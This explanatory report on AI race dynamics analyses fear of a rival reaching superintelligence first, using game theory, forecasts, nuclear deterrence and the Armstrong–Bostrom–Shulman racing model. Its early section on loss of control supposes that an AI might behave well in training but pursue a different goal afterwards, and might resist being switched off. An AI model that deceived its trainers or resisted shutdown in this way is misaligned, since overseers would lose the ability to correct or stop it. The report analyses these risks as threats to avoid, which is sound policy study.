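# The fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first, and how it drives states and companies to race

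## What the fear is and which beliefs it rests on

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all cognitive work. Nobody has built one, but some people who develop AI expect it within a year or two, and governments have begun to ask who will have it first. Some people fear that a rival will, and that coming second would be a catastrophe, perhaps one as bad as an accident with the technology. This fear gives them a reason to race, which means to develop AI faster, or with less care, than they would if they had no rival.

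Suppose two countries each have a project that might produce a superintelligence. Engineers in both countries tell their governments that if they switch the system on now, there is perhaps a one-in-five chance that nobody will be able to control it, and that two more years of testing would reduce the chance to one in fifty. Both governments would rather wait. But one of them worries that if it waits and its rival doesn't, the rival will expose everyone to the one-in-five risk and, if the system stays under control, will have the most powerful technology in history. So it orders its engineers to hurry. The other government has been reasoning the same way. When it sees the new data centres going up, it takes them as proof that it was right to worry and hurries too, so both end up running the larger risk they wanted to avoid.

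Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The example has two equilibria: both governments hurry, since one that slowed down alone would give the other the lead, or both wait. Such a game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and races only if it expects the other to race, is a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Inspectors who could reassure each government about the other would end a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each government would still gain by racing even if it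 knew the other was holding back. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that rational and well-informed states face a trust dilemma over superintelligence.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and many people expect it to come shortly before superintelligence. The boundary is vague, and The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) even claims that nobody knows how to define AGI. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including by defeating their nuclear deterrents.

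Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system, which in the worst case ends in human extinction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives two reasons why it is hard to rule out. Developers train a system by rewarding its behavior, but they learn little about why it behaves that way, so it may behave well in training and pursue a different goal afterwards. A system with almost any goal also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

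### The four beliefs

The governments in the example share four beliefs: that superintelligence is near, that whoever has it first will gain a decisive advantage, that the rival is trying to build it, and that the rival would either use it badly or build it carelessly. Any one of these could be false while the others were true, and the fear changes a great deal depending on which belief is dropped.

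If superintelligence is forty years off, a rival's programme looks like any other long-range research, and today's officials can leave most of the problem to their successors. If it is near but brings no decisive advantage, the country that comes second loses money and prestige but then catches up, as with electrification. Katzke and Futerman argue that when military capability improves gradually, other states can run their own projects and keep rough parity. States would still be rivals and might still hurry a good deal, but no government would have grounds to accept a sizeable chance of extinction to avoid coming second.

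The fear rests partly on the belief that the rival is trying to reach superintelligence first. If the rival isn't trying, a state that hurries has no competitor, but its false belief in a race can prompt the rival to start racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race takes hold. The defence analyst Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), raises the possibility that Chinese leaders may prefer to follow close behind and exploit what American companies work out first. He also observes that, for deterrence, what decision-makers believe about AGI matters more than how close it really is.

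The remaining belief is about how bad it would be for one side if its rival built superintelligence safely. This can be written as a number called enmity, and it varies enormously between pairs of rivals. The British government would presumably not risk the end of the world to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence first. If the fear is that the rival is careless rather than malicious, and will lose control of its system, finishing first helps only if the winner can then stop the loser from finishing too. So the argument "we must hurry because they are reckless" also depends on the winner gaining something close to a decisive advantage.

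Katzke and Futerman argue that these beliefs give people reason to fear their own side's project as well as a rival's. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence could overpower a superpower's armed forces must also think that losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. Such a large advantage would appear only if capabilities rose extremely fast, which is when control is likely to be hardest.

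### Why nearness matters

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, points out in the Perry World House volume that past arms control agreements with serious verification took years of negotiation and technical research, and that the superpowers set up nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them the danger of miscalculation. Rivals who expect superintelligence in a few decades have time for that process, but those who expect it in two years don't, and may see little point in starting to talk. The political scientist James Fearon argues mostly for calm in his chapter of the same volume, but he grants that shorter timelines would raise the risk of panicked responses.

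A close finish also changes how much a lead matters, because of the intelligence explosion. AI systems already do much of the coding in AI engineering. If they come to do most of the research as well, each generation will help build a better one sooner. Rendall and colleagues add that this feedback loop might extend beyond software to chip design and the factories that make chips. They cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in one decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down.

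Automating research could turn a small lead into a large one. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, put the leading Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. At a steady pace, the follower stays seven months' worth of progress behind. Suppose instead that the leader automates its research and goes ten times as fast, the equivalent of a century's progress in a decade, and that the follower reaches the same point seven months later. In those seven months the leader makes progress that would once have taken seventy. The follower is still seven months behind on the calendar, but its technology is now nearly six years behind at the old pace, and that gap remains for as long as both keep up the faster pace.

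The idea that a lead of months could become permanent rests on this picture, which assumes that progress jumps to the higher speed without delay. Even forecasters who take the explosion seriously allow for delays. In its August update, the AI Futures Project changed its model to account for developers having to train new systems before they benefit from better software, which made very fast explosions less likely in the model. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also assumed a one-in-four chance that, because of unknown bottlenecks, it would take at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything.

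### How near superintelligence looked in late 2026

Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response, gave this as the biggest single reason for bringing the project's dates forward. Paul Christiano, who once led safety research at OpenAI and joined the board of its foundation in September, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three, according to a Japanese summary of his interview, HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports an estimate that Alex Turner, formerly a researcher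 at Google DeepMind, had offered in October. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, welcomed the shift but worried that some people were overreacting. The slower estimates below predate the METR report.

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
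| Christiano, in HeadTopics | November 2026 | Superintelligence strong enough to overthrow a government | About one in three within a year |
| Turner, in NDTV | October 2026 | Superintelligence | Possibly a year to 18 months away |
| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Mueller, in Perry World House | September 2025 | AGI | Not before the 2030s |
| Survey of 2,778 experts, in Rendall and colleagues | 2023 | AI that outperforms humans at nearly all tasks | 50% by 2047 |

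Some of the spread in the estimates comes from their using different milestones. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as existing roughly when a company would rather rely on AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system might build a superintelligence, but it would not be one itself. More of the spread comes from the age of the estimates. The experts' 2023 estimates predate three years of progress, and Rendall and colleagues, who cite them, note that estimates have fallen quickly since.

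The fast forecasts have a different weakness in that they rely heavily on one report. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and it could not publish some of the underlying data, according to HeadTopics. Lifland and colleagues wrote in a hurry and admit that their modelling may contain errors. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration as large as the one they now infer.

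The forecasts had moved before, too. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, Halstead still gave that milestone only a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. When Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%. Even people who spend most of their time on these forecasts change them this much within a year. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence for any particular date, but better evidence that superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 is a real possibility.

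A real possibility is enough to cause the fear. A government that puts the chance at one in three has as much reason to worry about its rival as about most wars. The belief is also spreading beyond specialists. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, said in November that the choices of the next twelve months would set the course of mankind. The same week, Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the military news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

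Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they want one. People who repeat their dates often leave out this assumption. The dates describe what happens if the leading developers keep going at full speed, so when a leading government cites them as a reason to hurry, it is citing a forecast that depends partly on its own decision.

### Whether the first developer would gain a decisive advantage

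Experts and officials regularly liken the arrival of superintelligence to that of the atomic bomb, though Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the comparison. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in 2024, writing that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't." For that to happen, according to Katzke and Futerman, who quote him, superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear deterrents and bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. Rendall and colleagues report that people imagine AI defeating those deterrents by locating and destroying submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that lets nothing through.

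A sudden advance in AI need not make a state more powerful right away. Fearon, in the Perry World House volume, imagines an AI that works out how to make drone swarms fight superbly. People would still have to build the factories and settle the production methods, and the armed forces would then have to learn to use the swarms. Every stage involves thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and knowledge, and a smarter AI at the centre would not change that. Mueller assumes that wide adoption by major economies and militaries would take more than a few years after AGI arrives. A superintelligence with plenty of robots might well shorten the delay, but construction would still take time, and a rival with satellites could watch it happen.

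Rivals can also catch up by stealing. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe the model itself. In August the AI Futures Project judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against current AI agents, let alone a determined state. Theft would shrink a lead in ideas, but a thief needs chips to run what it steals, and Brundage expects computing hardware to remain a key difference between competitors. A leader that expects to lose its secrets has one more reason to use its lead quickly. According to HeadTopics, Christiano fears that leaks and competition between the US and China could leave people unable to stop even after they notice the danger.

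The deepest disagreement concerns nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask whether AGI will break the system of deterrence that has kept the superpowers from war for seventy years. Fearon thinks it very probably won't. He argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had another as an ally. Today its small arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, with far more warheads, tanks and money, has not even persuaded it to stop building bombs. An economic boom or a better army from AGI would add to a superiority that already achieves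 very little.

To escape this, a state with superintelligence would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them on the way. To destroy them, it would have to find submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, and hit them at almost the same moment. Small failures would compound. If a strike consisted of a thousand independent steps, each 99.9% reliable (invented figures that illustrate Fearon's worry), everything would go right only about 37% of the time. AI could make each step more reliable, but the state still could not rehearse the whole strike, so a leader would have to risk the country's cities on an estimate. Hacking the enemy's command system would probably disable it only for a while, and states can cut those systems off from outside networks or fall back on printed codes.

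Fearon thinks near-perfect missile defence would be even harder, because the attacker has so many ways around it. It can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It can instead smuggle small warheads into the enemy's country in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Russia has been working on Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo that no missile shield could stop, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. The argument is strong largely because few of these countermeasures require the threatened state to have AGI of its own.

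Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon's partial answer is that if we can assume a superintelligence has any power that physics allows, then no policy protects against it, and racing to acquire it makes no sense either, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. This is a good argument against people who want to race, but it does not show that such powers are impossible, and Fearon concedes that an AI capable of effective mind control would defeat his case.

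Timing is the more practical difficulty. Fearon's argument relies on the threatened state responding, and he acknowledges that the speed and effectiveness of its response would depend on politics and organisation. In the arithmetic above, the leader gains nearly six years' worth of new technology before the follower's research speeds up. A country with submarines at sea and mobile launchers is already hard to disarm and would probably keep its deterrent through such a period, but a country with a few warheads in known places might not. Rendall and colleagues also point out that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to strike in a crisis.

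So between great powers with well-protected arsenals, the case against a decisive advantage is stronger, at least for the first years. But it doesn't address every part of the fear. Fearon accepts that early users of AGI on the battlefield could gain against opponents without nuclear weapons, or seize marginal territory from those who have them. A company that fears a competitor has no deterrent. Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, which are what a government has in mind when it worries that its rival will be careless, and it is far from clear that nuclear weapons would deter a system that nobody commands.

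## Why a rival's victory can look almost as bad as extinction

A government that thinks a decisive advantage is possible still has to judge how bad it would be for its rival to hold one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) measures this with a number called enmity, or e. A team values its own successful AI project at 1, an AI disaster at 0, and another team succeeding first at 1 − e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper uses e in an equilibrium model of how much care competing teams take, but the measure is also useful without the model because it puts defeat and extinction on the same scale.

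Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1, meaning that a team hates its rivals so much that it prefers a disaster to their victory, but they set that case aside. Such people presumably exist, but the more common worry is about a government that sees a rival's success as only slightly better than extinction.

### Where high enmity comes from

One explanation comes from realism, a theory of international relations which holds that states put their own survival first because no higher authority protects them. Katzke and Futerman adopt a defensive version of realism to argue with people who want to race. They write that such a state treats being at an adversary's total mercy as a worst case. Human extinction is also a worst case, so the state sees the two as equally bad, and its enmity is 1.

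A rival's victory can look this bad even if the rival intends no harm. Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists write about "asymmetric strategic stability", a balance between unequal powers that lasts because each can still hurt the other. If the United States used superintelligence to make itself invulnerable, China would depend on American goodwill, however kind the American government was at the time. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written of military superiority leading to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. That prospect might appeal to people in Washington but alarm people in Beijing.

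The defeat might also last forever. Most conquered nations can hope to recover, as Poland did when it regained independence in 1918 after losing it in 1795. But *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could establish an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Rendall and colleagues find the fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable, since superintelligence would greatly increase a government's means of coercion and manipulation. Dictatorships have often fallen when soldiers refused to shoot or officials changed sides, and obedient machines in those roles would do neither.

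A careless rival may frighten a government as much as a hostile one, since its victory probably means extinction. Enmity, e, measures only how bad the rival's *safe* success would be, so it doesn't cover this fear, but the fear gives the government a similar reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which many developers disagree about what is safe and the least cautious one decides for everybody. Developers who consider themselves the most careful can take this as a reason to go first, but several developers can believe this about themselves at once.

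Company leaders may also worry that a competitor who builds superintelligence first will become a dictator or take less care, and founders of AI companies have voiced both worries. The first makes some sense if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of it, perhaps a single company or project leader, would have such an advantage over the rest of their own country. A company could therefore be as hostile to a competitor in the same city as a government is to a foreign power. Outsiders have some reason to discount what companies say about this, since the profit motive also gives companies a reason to hurry.

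### How much risk it can justify

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how enmity affects a government's choice between building superintelligence and abstaining. The government values its own success at 1, a world in which nobody builds at 1, a disaster at 0, and the rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures its enmity toward the rival. Let p be the chance that the government's own project ends in disaster, q the chance that the rival's does, and r the chance that the rival builds if the government abstains.

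Building is worth 1 − p. If the government abstains, there is a chance of 1 − r that nobody builds, which is worth 1. There is a chance of r that the rival builds, and the rival then avoids disaster with probability 1 − q, leaving the government with 1 − e. So abstaining is worth

1 − r + r(1 − q)(1 − e).

Building is the better choice when 1 − p is larger than this, which simplifies to

p < r(q + e − qe).

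The bracketed term is the government's expected loss if the rival builds superintelligence. Multiplying it by r accounts for the chance that the rival won't build it. The table gives the largest risk of disaster a government would accept if the rival's own risk is 10%.

| Enmity (e) | Rival certain to build (r = 1) | Even chance (r = 0.5) | One chance in five (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
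| 0.2 | 28% | 14% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 27.5% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 45.5% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 20% |

A government with an enmity of 0.9 would accept a 91% chance of extinction to compete with a rival that is certain to build superintelligence. It still wants to avoid extinction, but it expects losing to leave it with so little that even a small chance of winning is worth the risk.

If the two projects are equally dangerous, even slight enmity can be enough to make a government build. Suppose the rival is certain to build and the risk is the same whoever does it, so that r = 1 and p = q. Building is then the better choice whenever e is above 0, at any risk short of certainty. Even if the chance of disaster is 99%, the government faces the same 99% if it abstains, and it would rather be the winner in the remaining 1%. It accepts this risk because it believes the rival will build no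 matter what.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the rival probably won't build superintelligence. The United States is on the verge of building it and sees a 10% chance that doing so will lead to a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build, and it considers a Chinese decisive advantage just as bad as loss of control. A realist would predict that the United States builds. In the terms above, e = 1 and r = 0.2. The rival's risk q doesn't affect the result, since the United States considers both outcomes of China building equally bad. The limit is 20%, and the 10% risk is below it.

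This conclusion is fragile. If China's project also carries a 10% risk of disaster, the limit falls to 10% when enmity is about 0.44, and a government with less enmity than that should abstain. With enmity still at 1, a government should also abstain if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

The calculation also assumes that a government that builds will finish first. When the rival is certain to build anyway, dropping this assumption changes nothing, because the government still compares the same two outcomes. But the assumption matters a good deal in the example. Suppose the American project prompts China to start its own. Abstaining is worth 0.8 to the United States, while building is worth 0.9 multiplied by its chance of finishing first. Building is the better choice only if that chance is above 89%.

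In an example from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), military leaders estimate that giving their weapons more autonomy would mean a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while refraining would mean a 99% chance of losing a war. The overview suggests that rational leaders who see the war as a struggle for existence may take the 10% risk. They could rationally take it even if they thought defeat much less bad than extinction. If autonomy is sure to win the war and refraining carries no risk of extinction, the gamble makes sense as long as they consider defeat more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. The example depends on the 99% estimate, and military leaders can rarely justify such confidence.

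### "Better dead than Red"

Dan Hendrycks, Meta's Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, take the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to mean that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that officials in an AI race might reason the same way and "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

They do not recommend this gamble, and they write that it would amount to global Russian roulette if several powers took it. For example, suppose five developers each accept a 15% risk of disaster, the risks are independent, and no developer's success stops the others. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 56%, which is far more than any of them agreed to and more than any of them could reduce by much alone.

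Taken literally, the slogan expresses an enmity above 1, since the speaker would rather die than lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives it a weaker reading, in which people prefer a *risk* of death to defeat but can still think death is the worse of the two. Most Westerners who repeated the slogan were probably defending nuclear deterrence, and hoped that nobody would ever have to act on it. Deterrence can go wrong by accident, but a country with a deterrent plans to use it only if the enemy attacks. A government that builds a superintelligence it may not be able to control exposes everyone to the danger whatever the enemy does. So approval of deterrence during the Cold War is weak evidence of whether the same people would have accepted a gamble with superintelligence.

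Leaders have nonetheless taken double-digit risks of catastrophe. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". He was trying to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba, which mattered less than avoiding permanent subjection would. But he could step back at each stage, and a deal ended the crisis. A government may not be able to step back once a system is out of its control.

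### Arthur Compton and the burning atmosphere

The most famous statement of the opposite ranking comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the theoretical work on the bomb, warned Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse hydrogen nuclei in seawater or nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion released enough energy to start more, the reaction might spread around the planet.

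According to Physics Today, Compton met Oppenheimer's train and drove him to a vacation home on Otsego Lake in Michigan, where they discussed whether the bomb could ignite the air. Compton recalled in his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that they decided they needed more experiments. The physicist Hans Bethe estimated that the bomb would not produce enough heat or pressure to ignite the air. But nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so the physicists couldn't yet rule it out completely.

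In 1959 Compton told the story to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published it in *The American Weekly*. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes passages from her article. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis", Compton told her, than to risk ending mankind. By this account he thought extinction was far worse than Nazi rule, which was about as bad as a rival's victory could get, and that would put his enmity close to 0.

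Buck also reported that he would not have gone ahead if the calculated chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. H.C. Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated Buck's version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Bethe rejected the figure and replied that such a reaction had never been possible, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

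Soon after the war he was slightly less absolute, telling a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. Nautilus reports that the technical report that found no danger stayed classified until 1973, so Buck's readers could not have checked her figure against it. It seems more likely that Compton or Buck garbled something than that the physicists ever calculated a probability of three in a million.

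Hendrycks and colleagues repeat the threshold but place it after Germany's defeat. The timing matters because once Germany had lost, no enemy was close to a bomb, so r was near 0 and even a government with very high enmity should have accepted almost no risk. Compton's remark about the Nazis makes sense only while they could still win. The conversation by the lake took place then, which makes his ranking more impressive, if Buck reported it correctly.

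Whether a bomb can ignite the atmosphere depends on physics, so a German bomb would have been as dangerous as an American one, however careful the Germans were. If Germany had been certain to build and test a bomb, stopping the American project would not have saved anyone. Compton's position made sense only if Germany might fail, as it did, or might notice the danger and stop too.

The same goes for superintelligence to the extent that the danger comes from the difficulty of controlling it rather than from the carelessness of particular developers. One country's restraint then protects the world only if the others also hold back. But the physicists could measure and calculate until they were satisfied that the danger was tiny, and nobody knows how to do that for loss of control.

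### Whether the ranking holds up

Compton was speaking for mankind, and defenders of the harsher ranking can reply that governments speak for their own countries. The political scientist Nathan Sears thought this distinction mattered less than it seems. Katzke and Futerman quote his argument that there can be no states or nations without humanity, so any threat to humanity's survival also threatens every nation's. He concluded that states' failure to remove such threats is a problem for realism.

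Katzke and Futerman accept Sears's observation but reject his conclusion. A state might judge that removing a threat to humanity would expose the state itself to a more likely one, as the United States does in their example. They are right, but Sears's observation still implies that a state that cares most about its own survival cannot coherently prefer extinction to defeat, so its enmity can't be above 1.

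A rival's victory may also be less bad than extinction. Germany and Japan were at the mercy of their enemies in 1945, and both have since become rich democracies. Other conquered peoples suffered genocide, so a government can't count on such good treatment. But when a state falls, most of its people have usually survived, and they may think defeat is much better than extinction even if their generals see little difference.

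*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that argues that a moratorium is possible, uses a model in which extinction can be much worse than defeat. A safe victory is worth 1. The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0 to 1, and if it is below 1, the loser gets some of the benefits. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, can exceed the full value of a victory, and both sides suffer it no matter who caused the disaster.

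If victory scores 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a disaster −C, then rescaling so that disaster sits at 0 and victory stays at 1 gives an enmity of e = W/(1 + C). When the winner takes everything, W = 1. Enmity is then 0.5 if a disaster is as bad as victory is good, and 0.1 if it is nine times as bad. A government whose rival is certain to build with a 10% risk of disaster would accept a risk of up to 55% of its own in the first case and 19% in the second. People who put great weight on future generations would choose a far larger C.

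But the accepted risk never falls below the rival's own 10%, however large C becomes. Someone who cares only about avoiding extinction should still build if the rival is certain to do so and is more careless. This is the most respectable argument for going first, but it depends on being right about which side is more careless. A gentler alternative is to share AI safety methods, which Rendall and colleagues point out each state has a reason to do, since none wants its rivals to lose control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If shared safety methods cut the rival's risk from 10% to 1%, the risk that a fearful government could justify taking would also fall.

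Much of the remaining enmity depends on whether the defeat would be permanent. Suppose a government assigns an enmity of 0.9 to permanent subjection and 0.3 to a defeat it could eventually reverse. If it thinks the two are equally likely, its overall enmity is 0.6. Against a rival that is certain to build superintelligence, it would then accept a 64% risk of extinction, instead of the 91% it would accept if it were sure that defeat would be permanent. Espionage and well-hidden nuclear weapons both make a permanent defeat less likely, but neither would help much against a regime that had already conquered its rivals and was using superintelligence against their populations. There is no good historical evidence about how long such a regime would last. But extinction is certain to be permanent and a defeat is not, which is a reason to rate defeat as less bad than extinction.

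Roughly four people in five live in neither the United States nor China. An AI disaster would kill them too, but nobody has asked them how much risk they would accept to decide which superpower wins. Someone in Brazil who expected to live about equally well under either has an enmity near 0. If one superpower was certain to build superintelligence with a 10% risk of disaster, that person would want the other to build it first only if the other's risk was below 10%, while a government with an enmity of 0.9 would accept a risk of up to 91% to build it first itself.

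Some outsiders do care who wins. A global dictatorship would rule Brazilians too, and many of them might want very much to prevent it. But that concern rests on a claim about how the rival would treat the world, and a government should have to defend that claim separately from its wish to remain powerful.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that victory would be a complete success, even for the winning country's citizens. A system that could defeat every foreign army would also let the few people in charge of it overpower their compatriots, which would make a coup far more likely. Liberal democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of those few. To prevent this, the system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers ought to refuse illegal orders. Designing such a system takes time and public scrutiny, and a secret race allows for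 neither. If no effective limits were possible, the best available result might be what they call "enlightened despotism". Rendall and colleagues agree that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

People who want the United States to win can answer that its courts and elections make abuse less likely there than in China. Katzke and Futerman accept that an American-led world would be preferable, provided that the country keeps its liberal character. But victory could itself destroy that character. Suppose the danger of abuse reduces the value of one's own safe success from 1 to 0.8, while a world in which nobody builds is still worth 1. If the rival is again certain to build, a government with an enmity of 0.2 would now accept at most a 10% risk of disaster, down from 28%. At an enmity of 0.9, the limit falls only from 91% to 89%. People who are moderately afraid of the rival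 should therefore be more cautious if they also fear tyranny at home, but those who think losing is almost as bad as death will have little reason to change their minds.

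## How competition lowers safety in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Developers partly choose the risk of disaster, which this report has so far treated as a fixed number that a government accepts or refuses. They choose it when they decide how long to test a system and how much to spend on making it controllable. A developer with a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on both, and Armstrong and colleagues built their 2013 model to work out how much. The journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016, and Roussel and colleagues credit it as the first formal model of how a race to superintelligence can lower safety.

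### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because only the winner turns on its AI.

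The payoffs are the same as in the previous section, with a rival's success worth 1 − e. Every team feels the same enmity, e, towards every other team.

Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, and the most capable team possible is μ ahead of the least capable. So μ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 5, a strong team can take every precaution and still beat a weak team that takes none. If μ is close to 0, the most reckless team nearly always wins, and in the only equilibrium nobody takes any precautions. Nobody knows what μ is for superintelligence, so the percentages below can show whether the risk rises or falls, but not how large it actually is.

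### When nobody knows who is ahead

If the teams don't know their own capabilities or anyone else's, they are all in the same position, so we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find it, we consider what happens if one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

The cut raises the team's score by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. If the team wins because of the cut, it gets a project worth s on average instead of a rival's project worth s(1 − e), a gain of se. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ.

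The cut also has a cost. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its project is now more likely by ε to end in disaster. The expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, and

s = μ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, teams take complete precautions and s is 1. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If e falls to 0.5, the risk disappears. With five teams, the risk is 80% at e = 1 and 60% at e = 0.5. Adding teams raises the risk because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins. A team wins one race in five when there are five teams, compared with one in two when there are two, so cutting corners is less likely to harm it but raises its chance of winning by the same amount.

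The teams gain nothing from the added danger, because they all cut their safety by the same amount and each wins as often as before. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the model to study a scheme for sharing the profits of AI, gives the average team's payoff as the expected safety multiplied by 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took complete precautions.

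### When teams know how strong they are

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A strong team can expect to win without cutting many corners, so it has more to lose from a disaster and takes more care. It beats all its rivals with probability (x/μ)^(n − 1). Setting the gain from a small cut equal to its cost, as before, gives

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)),

where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The term 1 − s′(x) appears because stronger teams are also more careful, which leaves the scores closer together than the capabilities and makes it easier to overtake somebody. If we try a straight line, s(x) = kx, the equation becomes ke(n − 1) = 1 − k. Solving for k gives

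s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. The strongest team always wins, and its capability averages nμ/(n + 1), so the risk of disaster is

1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

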